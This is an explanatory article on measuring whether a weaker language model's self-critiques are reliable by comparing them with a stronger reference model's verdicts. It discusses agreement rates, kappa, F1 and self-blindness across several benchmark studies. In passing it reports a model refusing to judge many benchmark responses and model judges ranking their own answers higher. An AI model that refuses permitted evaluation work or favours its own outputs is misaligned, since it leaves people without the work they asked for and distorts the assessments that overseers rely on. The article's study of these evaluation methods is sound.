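# Using a Stronger Model to Check a Weaker Model's Self-Critique and Answers

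## What the check consists of and what it is meant to show

A language model can judge answers, including its own. Developers use this in a loop where the model writes an answer, judges it, and tries again if the verdict is bad. A *self-critique* is a model's verdict on its own answer, with or without a list of faults. The loop helps only if the self-critiques are reliable, which is doubtful for small models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) treats it as common knowledge that such models evaluate themselves unreliably.

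To find out how sound the self-critiques are, a researcher can pay qualified people to mark the same answers or have a stronger model mark them. In the second case, the model being assessed is the *weaker model*, and the stronger model, whose verdicts stand in for the truth, is the *reference model*. The published result is an *agreement rate*, the share of items on which the two models give the same verdict. A high agreement rate does not prove that the self-critiques are accurate, because *accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the truth, as established by a proof, a test, an answer key or qualified people.

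### One sum, from answer to count

In the OpenAI study *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise answers, including answers to addition problems. One problem is 505,579 + 900,050, and the answer being criticised is 1,505,629. The correct sum is 1,405,629. If the weaker model had produced that wrong answer, the check would run as follows.

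1. The researcher shows the weaker model the question and its answer and asks for a verdict. The prompt can be very short: Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, had models reply with only the letter A for "correct" or B for "incorrect". Other prompts also ask for the fault, which here is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
2. The reference model gets the same question and answer and gives its own verdict.
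3. The researcher compares the verdicts. If both models reject the sum, the item is a match. If one accepts it and the other rejects it, the item is a mismatch.
4. The researcher repeats this over many questions and reports the share of matches.

Two percentages that are easy to confuse come from the reference model's verdicts. *Answer correctness* is the share of the weaker model's answers that the reference model accepts. *Critique agreement* is the share of the weaker model's verdicts that the reference model agrees with. If both models reject the wrong sum, it lowers answer correctness but raises critique agreement. Over 100 such sums, the reference model might accept only 20 answers but agree with 88 of the weaker model's verdicts. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with 15.7% answer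 correctness and 95.3% critique agreement.

The two percentages alone are not enough to distinguish a model that adds badly and usually notices its mistakes from one that adds badly and rejects nearly everything it writes.

### Why a model does the marking

The most obvious reason to use a model instead of people is that people with the right training are scarce and slow. The labelling for Marro and colleagues took about 90 person-hours. Some answers are also too hard for people to grade. Few readers can certify a fifty-page proof, though many more could check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it.

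Saunders and colleagues observe that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding it, and they chose their arithmetic tasks so that a criticism would be easier to evaluate than the answer. In the sum above, someone told that the sixth digit should be 4 needs to check only one column. Since 5 + 9 is 14 and nothing carries in from the right, the digit is 4. If checking is this much easier than answering, a model that answers poorly might still judge well.

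The argument applies only to a fault that somebody has already named. If the critique is just "incorrect", the reference model has no specific claim to check and has to work through the whole problem. The weaker model also has no indication of where the fault is when it searches its own work.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using language models as judges, which they and others had already tried less formally. They compared the choices of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with those of 58 expert-level human labellers who read pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent votes included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

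These results did much to make the method respectable, but they concern preference rather than whether an answer was true. GPT-4 did worse at judging correctness. On ten maths questions, each judged in two orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when GPT-4 worked the problem before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution. It could solve some of the misgraded questions on its own, but the answer it was grading had misled it. Models have improved enormously since then, so these rates are out of date. The mechanism still matters here, because a reference model that is misled by the weaker model's mistake will also tend to agree with that model.

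*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a judge as a function that takes the item, the criteria, the type of evaluation (one item at a time, pairs or whole lists) and, optionally, a reference answer, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback. The check on self-critiques is usually a simple version of this, in which the judge evaluates one item at a time without a reference answer and the result is "accept" or "reject".

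### The four-cell table

Each item falls into one of four cells, depending on the two verdicts. For the 100 sums, where the reference model accepts 20 answers and there are 88 matches, the cells might look like this.

| | Reference model accepts | Reference model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker model accepts** | *a* = 16 | *b* = 8 | 24 |
| **Weaker model rejects** | *c* = 4 | *d* = 72 | 76 |
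| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *agreement rate* is the sum of the two matching cells divided by the number of cases, (*a* + *d*) / 100 = 88%. Answer correctness is the total of the left-hand column, 20%.

*Precision* and *recall* measure agreement on one kind of verdict at a time. For acceptance, precision is the share of the weaker model's acceptances that the reference model shares, *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 16/24, or 67%. Recall is the share of the reference model's acceptances that the weaker model also accepts, *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 16/20, or 80%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) = 32/44, or 73%.

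A researcher who wants to catch errors will count rejections instead, with *d* in place of *a*. Precision is then 72/76 (95%), recall 72/80 (90%) and F1 144/156 (92%). F1 has gone from 73% to 92% for the same table, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows which verdict was counted.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance. The weaker model accepts 24% of the answers and the reference model accepts 20%. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of items and both would reject 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%, so they would agree on 65.6% by chance. The observed agreement is 88%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (88 − 65.6) / (100 − 65.6) = 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

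The example below shows why several measures are useful. It compares the weaker model from the table with a model that rejects all 100 answers on the same test without reading them.

| Measure | Weaker model | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 88% | 80% |
| F1, counting acceptances | 73% | 0% |
| F1, counting rejections | 92% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0 |

Anyone who saw only the agreement rate, or only the F1 for rejections, would think the two judges nearly equal.

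Even together, kappa and the agreement rate don't show which kind of mismatch is more common. The *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, compares two imaginary tests with the same older method on 572 people. Each new test matches the older method on 96.5% of them. But test A misses 19 of the 59 people whom the older method calls positive, while test B misses 1 of 41. The FDA therefore discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone, and asks for the full table.

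### Sensitivity and specificity need the truth

Two more measures look like recall. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct items that a judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of truly incorrect items that it rejects. Neither can be calculated from the four-cell table, because its columns show the reference model's judgments, not how many of the 100 sums are truly correct. The column fractions 16/20 and 72/80 therefore can't be reported as sensitivity and specificity.

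The FDA reserves the terms *sensitivity* and *specificity* for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing the truth. A reference model is not a reference standard in this sense. For comparisons with anything less, the FDA's guidance uses the same calculations but calls the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*. For the 100 sums, these are 80% and 90%.

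Another example in the guidance shows why this wording matters. A new test and an older one match on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Once the true condition of all 220 is known, 7 of the 211 matches prove to be *shared errors*, cases where both tests are wrong in the same way. The positive percent agreement was 90.9%, while the new test's real sensitivity is 86.3%. The new test was right in 8 of the 9 mismatches, so the comparison had counted 8 correct results against it. Its overall accuracy is 96.4%, very near the agreement rate, but only because the 7 shared errors and 8 correct disagreements almost cancel out, which no one could have known from the original four cells.

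### Three claims, from weakest to strongest

The most modest claim a study can make is that the two models agree. The four-cell table is enough to support this claim for the questions and prompts tested. Agreement is what a company needs to measure if it already trusts an expensive model's verdicts and wants to know whether a cheap model's self-critiques could replace them.

A stronger claim is that the self-critique is accurate. That requires the reference model to be right on these items, and accuracy on similar-looking items may not carry over. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, measured small models' confidence in their own answers and at first used a judge model to label which answers were right. Overall, the judge matched human reviewers on 80.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.60. On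 multiple-choice exam questions, though, it accepted 66.0% of responses, while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. Part of that gap arose because the reviewers also rejected correct options that came with a wrong justification. But the judge also accepted 55 responses that chose the wrong option. Under its labels, a model that wrongly approved those answers would have earned credit for each one. Yeom and colleagues dropped the judge for these questions and matched the option letters against the key. Their judge was no bigger than the largest model it marked, and a much stronger one might have done better, but it still took human labels to find the problem.

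The strongest claim is that the weaker model can find its own errors. High accuracy does not establish this, even when measured against an answer key, because a model that rejects nearly every answer will score well if most of its answers are wrong. Ye and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, to judge its own answers to questions about events after its training. It had answered 33% of them correctly, and its verdicts were 66% accurate. On academic questions drawn from its training data, it had answered 76% correctly, but its verdicts were only 28% accurate. Ye and colleagues attribute the low precision and recall on the recent events to overconfidence. A tendency to reject answers fits the numbers better, since a model that rejected every answer would have scored 67% on the recent events and 24% on the academic questions. They acknowledge that they did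 not examine how often each model labeled answers "correct" and "incorrect".

A judge can also reject a wrong answer by luck. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read the reasoning behind a weak judge's verdicts on another model's answers. Depending on the format, they called 30–75% of its correct rejections lucky, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. In a four-cell table, these rejections would all count as successes.

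A model's written critique can also understate what it knows. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to describe the flaws, and found no clear sign that the second ability caught up as models grew. They infer that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as criticism. So when a model correctly labels an answer "incorrect" but names no fault, it may be guessing, or it may be relying on knowledge that it did not write down. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models verify their own solutions much more accurately after explicit training. To show that a model finds its errors, though, a study has to collect the faults the model names and have someone confirm them.

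## A published example examined cell by cell

Marro and colleagues designed their benchmark for a time when people can no longer write hard enough mathematics questions or grade the answers. Models write the questions and grade the answers, and humans settle only some of the disputes. This works only if a model can judge answers it could not have produced itself. After the main experiments, Marro and colleagues tested that assumption by having GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, grade the work of all the other models.

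### Where the critiques come from

Eight models took part. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the four strongest were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models then answered each question, which produced 2,464 candidate answers.

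The other models could object that a question was ill-posed or that its author had answered it wrongly, and a single upheld objection removed it. The author got up to five attempts per area. The 271 questions that passed made 1,897 pairs of a question and a model due to answer it. The model gave no answer in 78 of these pairs.

The model that wrote each question then judged the remaining answers to it, 1,819 in all. These judgments are *cross-critiques*, meaning verdicts on answers that another model wrote. The critics accepted 1,201 answers, which received no further review, and alleged a fault in the other 618. For each alleged fault, the critic and the answering model held a short debate, and the six uninvolved models then voted on whether the fault was real. A unanimous vote stood, and a split vote went to a human with a Master's or PhD in mathematics or computer science.

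In one case, the answer called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the "trace norm", which is a different measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed this out and the answering model conceded. Five of the judges upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone split the panel by voting against it, despite acknowledging in its written reasoning that the criticism was valid.

### GPT-5.4's verdicts on the eight models

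Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting as a proxy for the truth because they considered it substantially stronger than any of the eight models. They report no comparison of its verdicts with their human labels. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is calculated from their agreement rates using a formula derived further down.

| Model | Answer correctness | Critique agreement | Critique F1 | F1 from the formula |
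|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 0.989 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.974 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.445 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| GPT-4o | 0.391 | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Phi-4 | 0.315 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.157 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.976 |

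Answer correctness ranges from 16% to 99%, while critique agreement stays between 88% and 96%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is easier than avoiding them, so a judge does not need to be able to solve the problem.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the worst at answering, has the second-highest critique agreement of the eight models in the table, above Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. Something other than skill is probably keeping the agreement rates high, though it is also possible that checking university mathematics takes almost no mathematical ability. The F1 scores give a way to look for that other factor.

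### What the F1 scores imply

The four cells are the same as before, but are now shares of all critiques, so *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1. With acceptance as the positive class, F1 is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

Now suppose the two models never both reject, so that *d* = 0. The agreement rate is then just *a*, the share that both accept, and the disagreements *b* + *c* make up the remaining 1 − *a*. Substituting gives

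F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + 1 − *a*) = 2*a* / (1 + *a*).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this gives 1.906 / 1.953 = 0.976, which matches the published F1. The results for Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-4o also match. Those for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and Phi-4 match after allowing for rounding in the agreement rates. The results for the other two models, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, differ from the published values by about 0.001.

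So the F1 column adds almost nothing. Anyone with the agreement rates could have filled it in.

An empty both-reject cell has a worse consequence for Cohen's kappa. If *d* = 0, the weaker model accepts a share 1 − *c* of the answers and the reference model accepts 1 − *b*. Two judges with those acceptance rates and unrelated verdicts would agree on

(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) + *bc* = 1 − *b* − *c* + 2*bc*.

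The observed agreement is 1 − *b* − *c*, which is smaller by 2*bc*. Therefore

kappa = −2*bc* / (1 − chance agreement).

Neither *b* nor *c* can be negative, so kappa cannot be above zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the disagreements total 4.7%. Kappa would be between −0.02 and 0, depending on how they split between *b* and *c*, so the 95.3% agreement rate would be no better than chance.

However, the published figures do not prove that the cell is empty. When *a* is large, F1 barely changes with *d*, so rounding to three decimals hides sizable differences in *d*. For GPT-5.2, *d* must be between about 1% and 6% to match the printed numbers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 3%. Even within that narrow range, the value of *d* makes a large difference to what the model might be able to do. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 critiques that both fit GPT-3.5 Turbo's published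 row.

| | No matching rejections | A few matching rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 953 | 936 |
| Only the weaker model accepts | 24 | 24 |
| Only the reference model accepts | 23 | 23 |
| Both reject | 0 | 17 |
| **Agreement rate** | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| **F1, counting acceptances** | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| **Reference model's rejections that the weaker model shares** | 0 of 24 | 17 of 41 |

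The weaker model misses every answer that the reference model rejects in the left-hand column, but catches 41% of them in the right-hand column. For someone who wants to use GPT-3.5 Turbo to find mistakes, this is the most important difference in the table, yet the published figures are the same in both cases.

If F1 counts acceptances, matching rejections make up at most a few percent of the critiques, so the comparison hardly tests whether a model can recognise a bad answer. The critiques may still be correct, since a judge shown 100 sound answers is right to accept them all.

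### Which critiques the table covers

The calculation so far assumes that F1 was computed with "accept" as the positive verdict, but Marro and colleagues do not say which verdict they used. If it was "reject", the same algebra applies with *a* and *d* exchanged, and the nearly empty cell is the one where both models accept. They also do not say how many critiques each rate is based on, or how they reduced the critics' four possible verdicts ("correct", "incorrect", "insufficient" and "obscure") to two.

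The question authors rejected 34% of the 1,819 answers they judged, and GPT-5.4 disagreed with each model on at most 12% of critiques. If the table covered all these cross-critiques, the two models would have agreed in rejecting at least 22% of the answers (34 − 12) and in accepting at least 54% (66 − 12), so neither cell could be nearly empty. The table must therefore rest on some other set of critiques, in which one verdict is rare.

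One possibility is that the 95.3% covers criticism of the authors' own answers to the 271 questions that got through. Those answers had survived every objection, so most were presumably right, and a critic that accepted whatever it read would have agreed with GPT-5.4 nearly every time. If so, the figure has almost no bearing on catching errors.

The scores may instead cover only the alleged faults, since no other critiques went to the judges. Every critic's verdict would then be a rejection, so precision for rejections would equal the agreement rate, recall would be 100%, and F1 would again be 2 × agreement / (1 + agreement), although GPT-5.2's F1 is slightly lower than this formula gives. This reading makes the weak models look much better. Kappa would be zero only because the selection left out all the acceptances, and it would be impressive for 95% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's allegations to hold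 up if only about a third of the answers it read were faulty. The 95% figure would still leave out every fault the model overlooked.

The models may also have judged different material. In the main rounds, each model judged only the answers to its own questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 8 questions in those rounds and at most 56 answers to judge, while GPT-5.2 had 44 questions and up to 308 answers. The questions also differ in difficulty. One of GPT-3.5 Turbo's is a short exercise in finding the radical of the ideal generated by *x*² − 4 in the integer polynomials. One of GPT-5.2's requires two proofs about a map of the torus to itself and an exact value for its entropy. If the table draws on those rounds, easier material could explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo outranks models that are much better at mathematics. One more disagreement among 56 critiques would also lower its rate by nearly two percentage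 points.

Before submitting a critique, each model reviewed it and could revise it, for up to five rounds. The agreement rates are for the final critiques, and agreement might be lower for a model's first verdict.

### The self-critiques in the same study

The benchmark does contain self-critiques. Before submitting its own question and answer, each model graded them pass or fail and revised them after a fail, for up to five rounds. The other models then challenged whatever had passed. The results for the 44 areas were as follows.

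| Model | Passed its own check | Refuted by other models | Share of passes refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43 | 35 | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 44 | 29 | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44 | 9 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 7 | 16% |
| Each of the four strongest models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Only 8 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 43 passes survived, even though the model's critiques supposedly agree with a strong judge 95.3% of the time. The share of passes that failed, 81%, is uncertain with so few cases, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works well for small samples, still runs from about 67% to 90%.

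The two results are compatible because most critiques in the study are cross-critiques, and how accurate a critic appears depends heavily on whose answers it judges. Based on the answer correctness column, a judge that accepts every answer would agree with GPT-5.4 on 98.9% of DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's answers but only 15.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A weak model that approves too readily will therefore score well when judging strong models' answers and badly when judging its own, so the 95.3% can't be used as the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo's self-critiques.

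The 81% is also an imperfect measure of self-critique. A refuted package may contain an ill-posed question rather than a wrong answer. The standard was also strict, since one upheld objection from any of seven critics was enough to refute a package. However, a model that failed could try again with a new question, up to five times, so other models probably refuted more than 81% of all GPT-3.5 Turbo's packages. The table also includes only the outcome of each self-check, which was a pass in 351 of 352 areas across the eight models. It omits the number of drafts that the models failed and revised along the way, so readers can't tell from it how often a self-check correctly caught a bad draft or needlessly failed a good one.

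### The evidence on the authors' side

The main experiment is better evidence that models can find errors than the GPT-5.4 comparison is. The panels unanimously upheld 566 of the alleged faults and unanimously rejected 10, and 44 went to humans. These add up to 620, two more than the number of rejected answers. In the final tally, the question authors won 671 of the 1,897 pairs. The other model gave no answer in 78 of those 671, which leaves 593 upheld allegations out of 618, or 96%.

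That rate is high, and it concerns rejections, the verdict that matters for catching mistakes. But it mostly reflects strong critics, because the four strongest models wrote 176 of the 271 questions. Nobody adjudicated the 1,201 acceptances, so the number of faults the critics missed is unknown.

The most direct evidence about weak models comes from an experiment in which Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models and hid the names of the models in the dispute. All eight, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, consistently agreed with the humans. When the models were ranked as answerers using these decisions, the rankings had rank correlations of 0.98 to 1 with those based on human decisions. With eight models, 0.98 means that only two neighbours swapped places. GPT-3.5 Turbo's decisions reproduced the human-based order exactly. On their project page, Marro and colleagues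 conclude informally that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

The rank correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Humans had settled only 44 of the 1,897 outcomes, about 2%. If the substitute adjudicators decided only those, even a very poor one could not have changed the rankings much. The direct agreement with humans is stronger evidence, especially since the model judges had split on these claims, which were presumably harder than most.

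But an adjudicator has an easier job than a critic. It gets a specific alleged fault and a transcript in which both sides argue about it, and sometimes, as with the misnamed norm, the answering model has already admitted the mistake. The judges are instructed to treat such a concession as confirmation. Success at adjudication supports the earlier point that checking a named fault is easier than answering the question. The result doesn't carry over to self-critique, because a model that criticises its own answer starts without a named fault and has no opponent to concede one.

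The benchmark's answerer rankings also correlate at 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three outside sets of human-written competition problems. This would not happen if the critics' and judges' verdicts were mostly noise. Still, the eight models differ so much in ability that the benchmark could rank them correctly even if many verdicts on individual answers were wrong.

Marro and colleagues tried once to estimate how many wrong answers the critics had let through. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. They gave GPT-5.4 pairs of answers that had survived criticism, and it judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible. It judged 3 of 1,570 pairs incompatible among the four strongest models, and 66 of 429 (15%) among pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

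The low overall rate is reassuring about the strong models' answers, but it underestimates missed errors because many faults do not produce a contradiction. Many of the questions ask for a proof, and a flawed proof of a theorem reaches the same conclusion as a sound one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers suggest how large the underestimate could be. At least 62 of them survived criticism, and 9 of those contradicted Claude 4.5 Opus's answer to the same question. But GPT-5.4 accepted only 15.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, or about 42 if that rate refers to the same 271 questions. In that case, GPT-5.4 considered at least 20 of the surviving answers wrong, more than twice the number of contradictions. GPT-5.4 made both sets of judgments, so neither count would include any error that it shares with the critics.

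## Choosing what to compare and which items to use

Marro and colleagues' agreement rates are hard to interpret mostly because readers can't tell which verdicts they include. A researcher planning a new check has to decide what counts as one item, whose answers the weaker model will judge, what the reference model will see, and how many answers should be wrong. Each choice can change the result a lot, so it is best to settle them before either model runs.

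### Answers, verdicts or faults

The reference model can mark the weaker model's answers, its verdicts on those answers, or the individual faults it names. Marking the answers alone shows only whether they are correct. Comparing verdicts fills the four-cell table. This takes little work, and it is the only option if the weaker model replies with just "correct" or "incorrect". But if the weaker model also explains its rejections, comparing verdicts ignores the explanations and will miss cases where it rejected a wrong answer for a made-up reason.

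*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's attempt to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The model showed that a curve with the shortest perimeter would have to be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest. The fatal error is in step 9, because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 also mixes up a sign convention, but that error is easy to repair. A critic that rejected the proof because of the sign error, or because of a nonexistent error in another step, would still reach the right verdict.

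Kong and colleagues had experts with PhD-level training in mathematics annotate 888 proofs written by models. The experts marked the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, and explained what was wrong. They read the whole proof rather than stopping at the first mistake, because model-written proofs often contain trivial slips before the serious one.

The models under test then judged the proofs and explained their judgments. Another model, which Kong and colleagues call the *meta-verifier*, compared each critique with the experts' notes but did not grade the proof again. A fault named in a critique counted as a match only if it was in the same step as the experts' fault, the reason given was materially the same, and the text of the proof supported it. The meta-verifier then assigned the critique to one of four levels.

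| Level | What the critique achieved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Right verdict, all the relevant faults, no significant false ones | 1 |
| Basic match | Right rejection for the fatal error, but with lesser faults missed or a few minor false ones added | 0.75 |
| Poor match | Right rejection, but without the fatal error or mainly for false reasons | 0.5 |
| Wrong polarity | Wrong verdict | 0 |

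A critique that cited only the sign convention in the perimeter proof would match the expert's notes poorly. The meta-verifier, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. That rate is high for a modest model, but matching a critique to an expert's notes is much easier than finding the fault.

The eleven models tested had an average specificity of 57.5% when scored on their verdicts alone. The average fell by 12.3 points when their reasons were scored too. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, dropped from 73.3% to 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only from 37.9% to 35.0%, so it rejected far fewer bad proofs than GPT-5.5 but usually had a good reason when it did.

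The scores still overstate the critics' performance, because a rejection for an invented reason earns half a point. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.75 points per correct rejection (55.1/73.3). It would get this average if every rejection were a basic match, but also if half were exact matches and half were poor ones. Up to half of its correct rejections could therefore have missed the fatal error. A study that uses this method should publish the number of critiques at each level as well as the average.

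Verdicts on ordinary problems show the same weakness. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate critiques from an earlier benchmark. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those critiques (26.0% of the total) were of low quality. Critiques with a wrong verdict were more often of high quality (78%) than those with a right one (68%), so in this sample a right verdict was no sign of a good critique. Tang and colleagues scored the corrected answer that each critique led to. This rewards useful critiques, but a model can also get credit by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem again, so they adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage that.

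Without expert notes, the reference model can check each fault that the weaker model names, which gives the share of those faults that are real. To measure the share of all real faults that the weaker model found, the reference model has to list the faults itself before it sees the weaker model's list. If the reference model lists 120 faults and the weaker model named 30 of them, the weaker model found 25% by the reference model's count.

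A researcher could also show the weaker model two of its own answers and ask which is better. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models score their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Using pairs to choose the final answer improved the share of problems solved by up to 10% over scoring solutions one at a time. When models scored solutions one at a time, they often gave high marks to plausible wrong ones. So a model may tell its good answers from its bad ones better than its separate verdicts suggest. But the better of two answers can still be wrong, so if the weaker model will have to accept or reject single answers in use, the check should test single verdicts.

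### Self-critique or cross-critique

Cross-critiques are convenient because every critic can judge the same stored answers. Self-critiques need new answers from each model, and the mistakes a model makes may be the ones it has trouble detecting.

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, an early study, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) generated answers with five sizes of PaLM 2, then a leading Google model. They took the true label for each answer, right or wrong, from answer keys and program tests. For each question and model size they chose one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, larger models were better at judging their own answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, self-critique stayed near chance at every size. It was also poor on programming problems.

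Luo and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2's wrong answers in mathematics came mainly from slips in reasoning or calculation, which a second look can catch. They suggest that its wrong answers on TruthfulQA came from something false it had learned, which also affected its judgment of those answers. They did not test this explanation, and PaLM 2 is long obsolete, but later work on factual knowledge is fairly consistent with it.

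*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it, so for a time checking was easier than answering. After further training on a replacement for each fact, the models began to give the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they often accepted both the old one and the new one. A model that accepts both can't use self-critique to weed out the old answer.

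Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was also better at checking answers than producing them. It gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013, but when shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. This looks promising for self-critique, but the researchers supplied the false scores. A model may be less likely to reject a wrong score it produced itself, because it has already found that score plausible.

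The plausibility of a wrong answer makes a large difference to how often a model changes it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model given planted wrong answers changed its answer on 75% of trials with a hard error, 93% with an easy one and 99% with an unrelated one. The detection rate on planted errors therefore depends heavily on how subtle the errors are, so the weaker model's own wrong answers are a better test.

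Self-critique is hard to compare with cross-critique because the answers being critiqued differ, as well as who wrote them. Tang and colleagues had six models solve problems from eight datasets, then criticise and correct their own solutions. Five of the models became less accurate, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o1-mini gained 3.3 points, but much of this came from datasets where its first answers had been unusually poor. On one set of science questions, it initially scored 68%, while the others scored 87–94%.

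The same models seemed much better at cross-critique, but their results are weak evidence that they can find faults in another model's solution. About half of the solutions they received were correct, and their corrections raised that to 55–66%. Four of the six models had scored higher when they answered the same questions from scratch, so those four could have done better by ignoring the solutions they were given.

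*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models find errors in their own reasoning about sound recordings and in other models' reasoning. The test has 3,872 chains of reasoning divided into 23,497 steps. Two AI models labelled the steps, and people reviewed some of the labels. Four of the six models that wrote the reasoning were worse at judging their own than other models'. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics. Zhao and colleagues call this *self-blindness* and suggest that a model repeats its flawed assumptions when it checks its work.

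That may be right, but strong models probably also make subtler mistakes. If so, other critics would have trouble judging Qwen3-Omni's reasoning too, and the gap would be due more to the reasoning than to who judged it. Having several models judge one another's answers as well as their own would separate the two explanations.

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) provide data of this kind in *UDHRBench*. They put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots, and experts labelled the 4,496 responses. Models from the same four families then judged the responses. Raad and colleagues report that self-evaluation was 1–3 points worse than judging other models' responses. The table shows scores for three of the judges when the prompt included examples. The scores are weighted F1, the average of the F1 for each verdict, weighted by how many items have that label.

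| Judge | ChatGPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | **0.891** | 0.909 | 0.901 |
| Grok | 0.899 | **0.867** | 0.888 |
| Gemini | 0.909 | 0.890 | **0.898** |

The self-evaluations, in bold, average 0.885, and the other six scores average 0.899. Each judge and each set of answers appears once among the three self-evaluations and twice among the other six scores, so a strict judge or a difficult set of answers affects both averages equally. Scores are therefore 1.4 points lower when a model judges its own family. With the two prompts that had no examples, the same calculation gives gaps of 1.2 and 0.9 points. The fourth model, Qatar's Fanar, is missing from the table because it refused to judge many responses.

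So the penalty for self-critique was real but small in this case. It might have been larger if each model had judged its own answers. Here GPT-4o-mini, for example, judged ChatGPT 5.1's responses.

The prompt can also bias a model's confidence in an answer by indicating who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in some wrong answers was up to 60% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and close to zero when it presented the answer as the user's. Hiding the author won't remove every bias, though. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher on average than other judges ranked the same answers, and knowing who had written them did not explain the difference.

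If the claim is about self-critique, the weaker model has to judge its own answers, in the same format it will see in use. It also helps to have models of similar ability critique the same answers, because this shows whether a low score comes from the judge or from answers that are hard to judge.

### What the reference model sees

The reference model can judge an answer without seeing the self-critique, and a program can then compare the two verdicts. Alternatively, the reference model can read the self-critique and judge whether it is right. The second method takes one fewer step and seems more natural when the critique names faults, but the reference model may accept a critique that it would have disagreed with if it had judged the answer independently.

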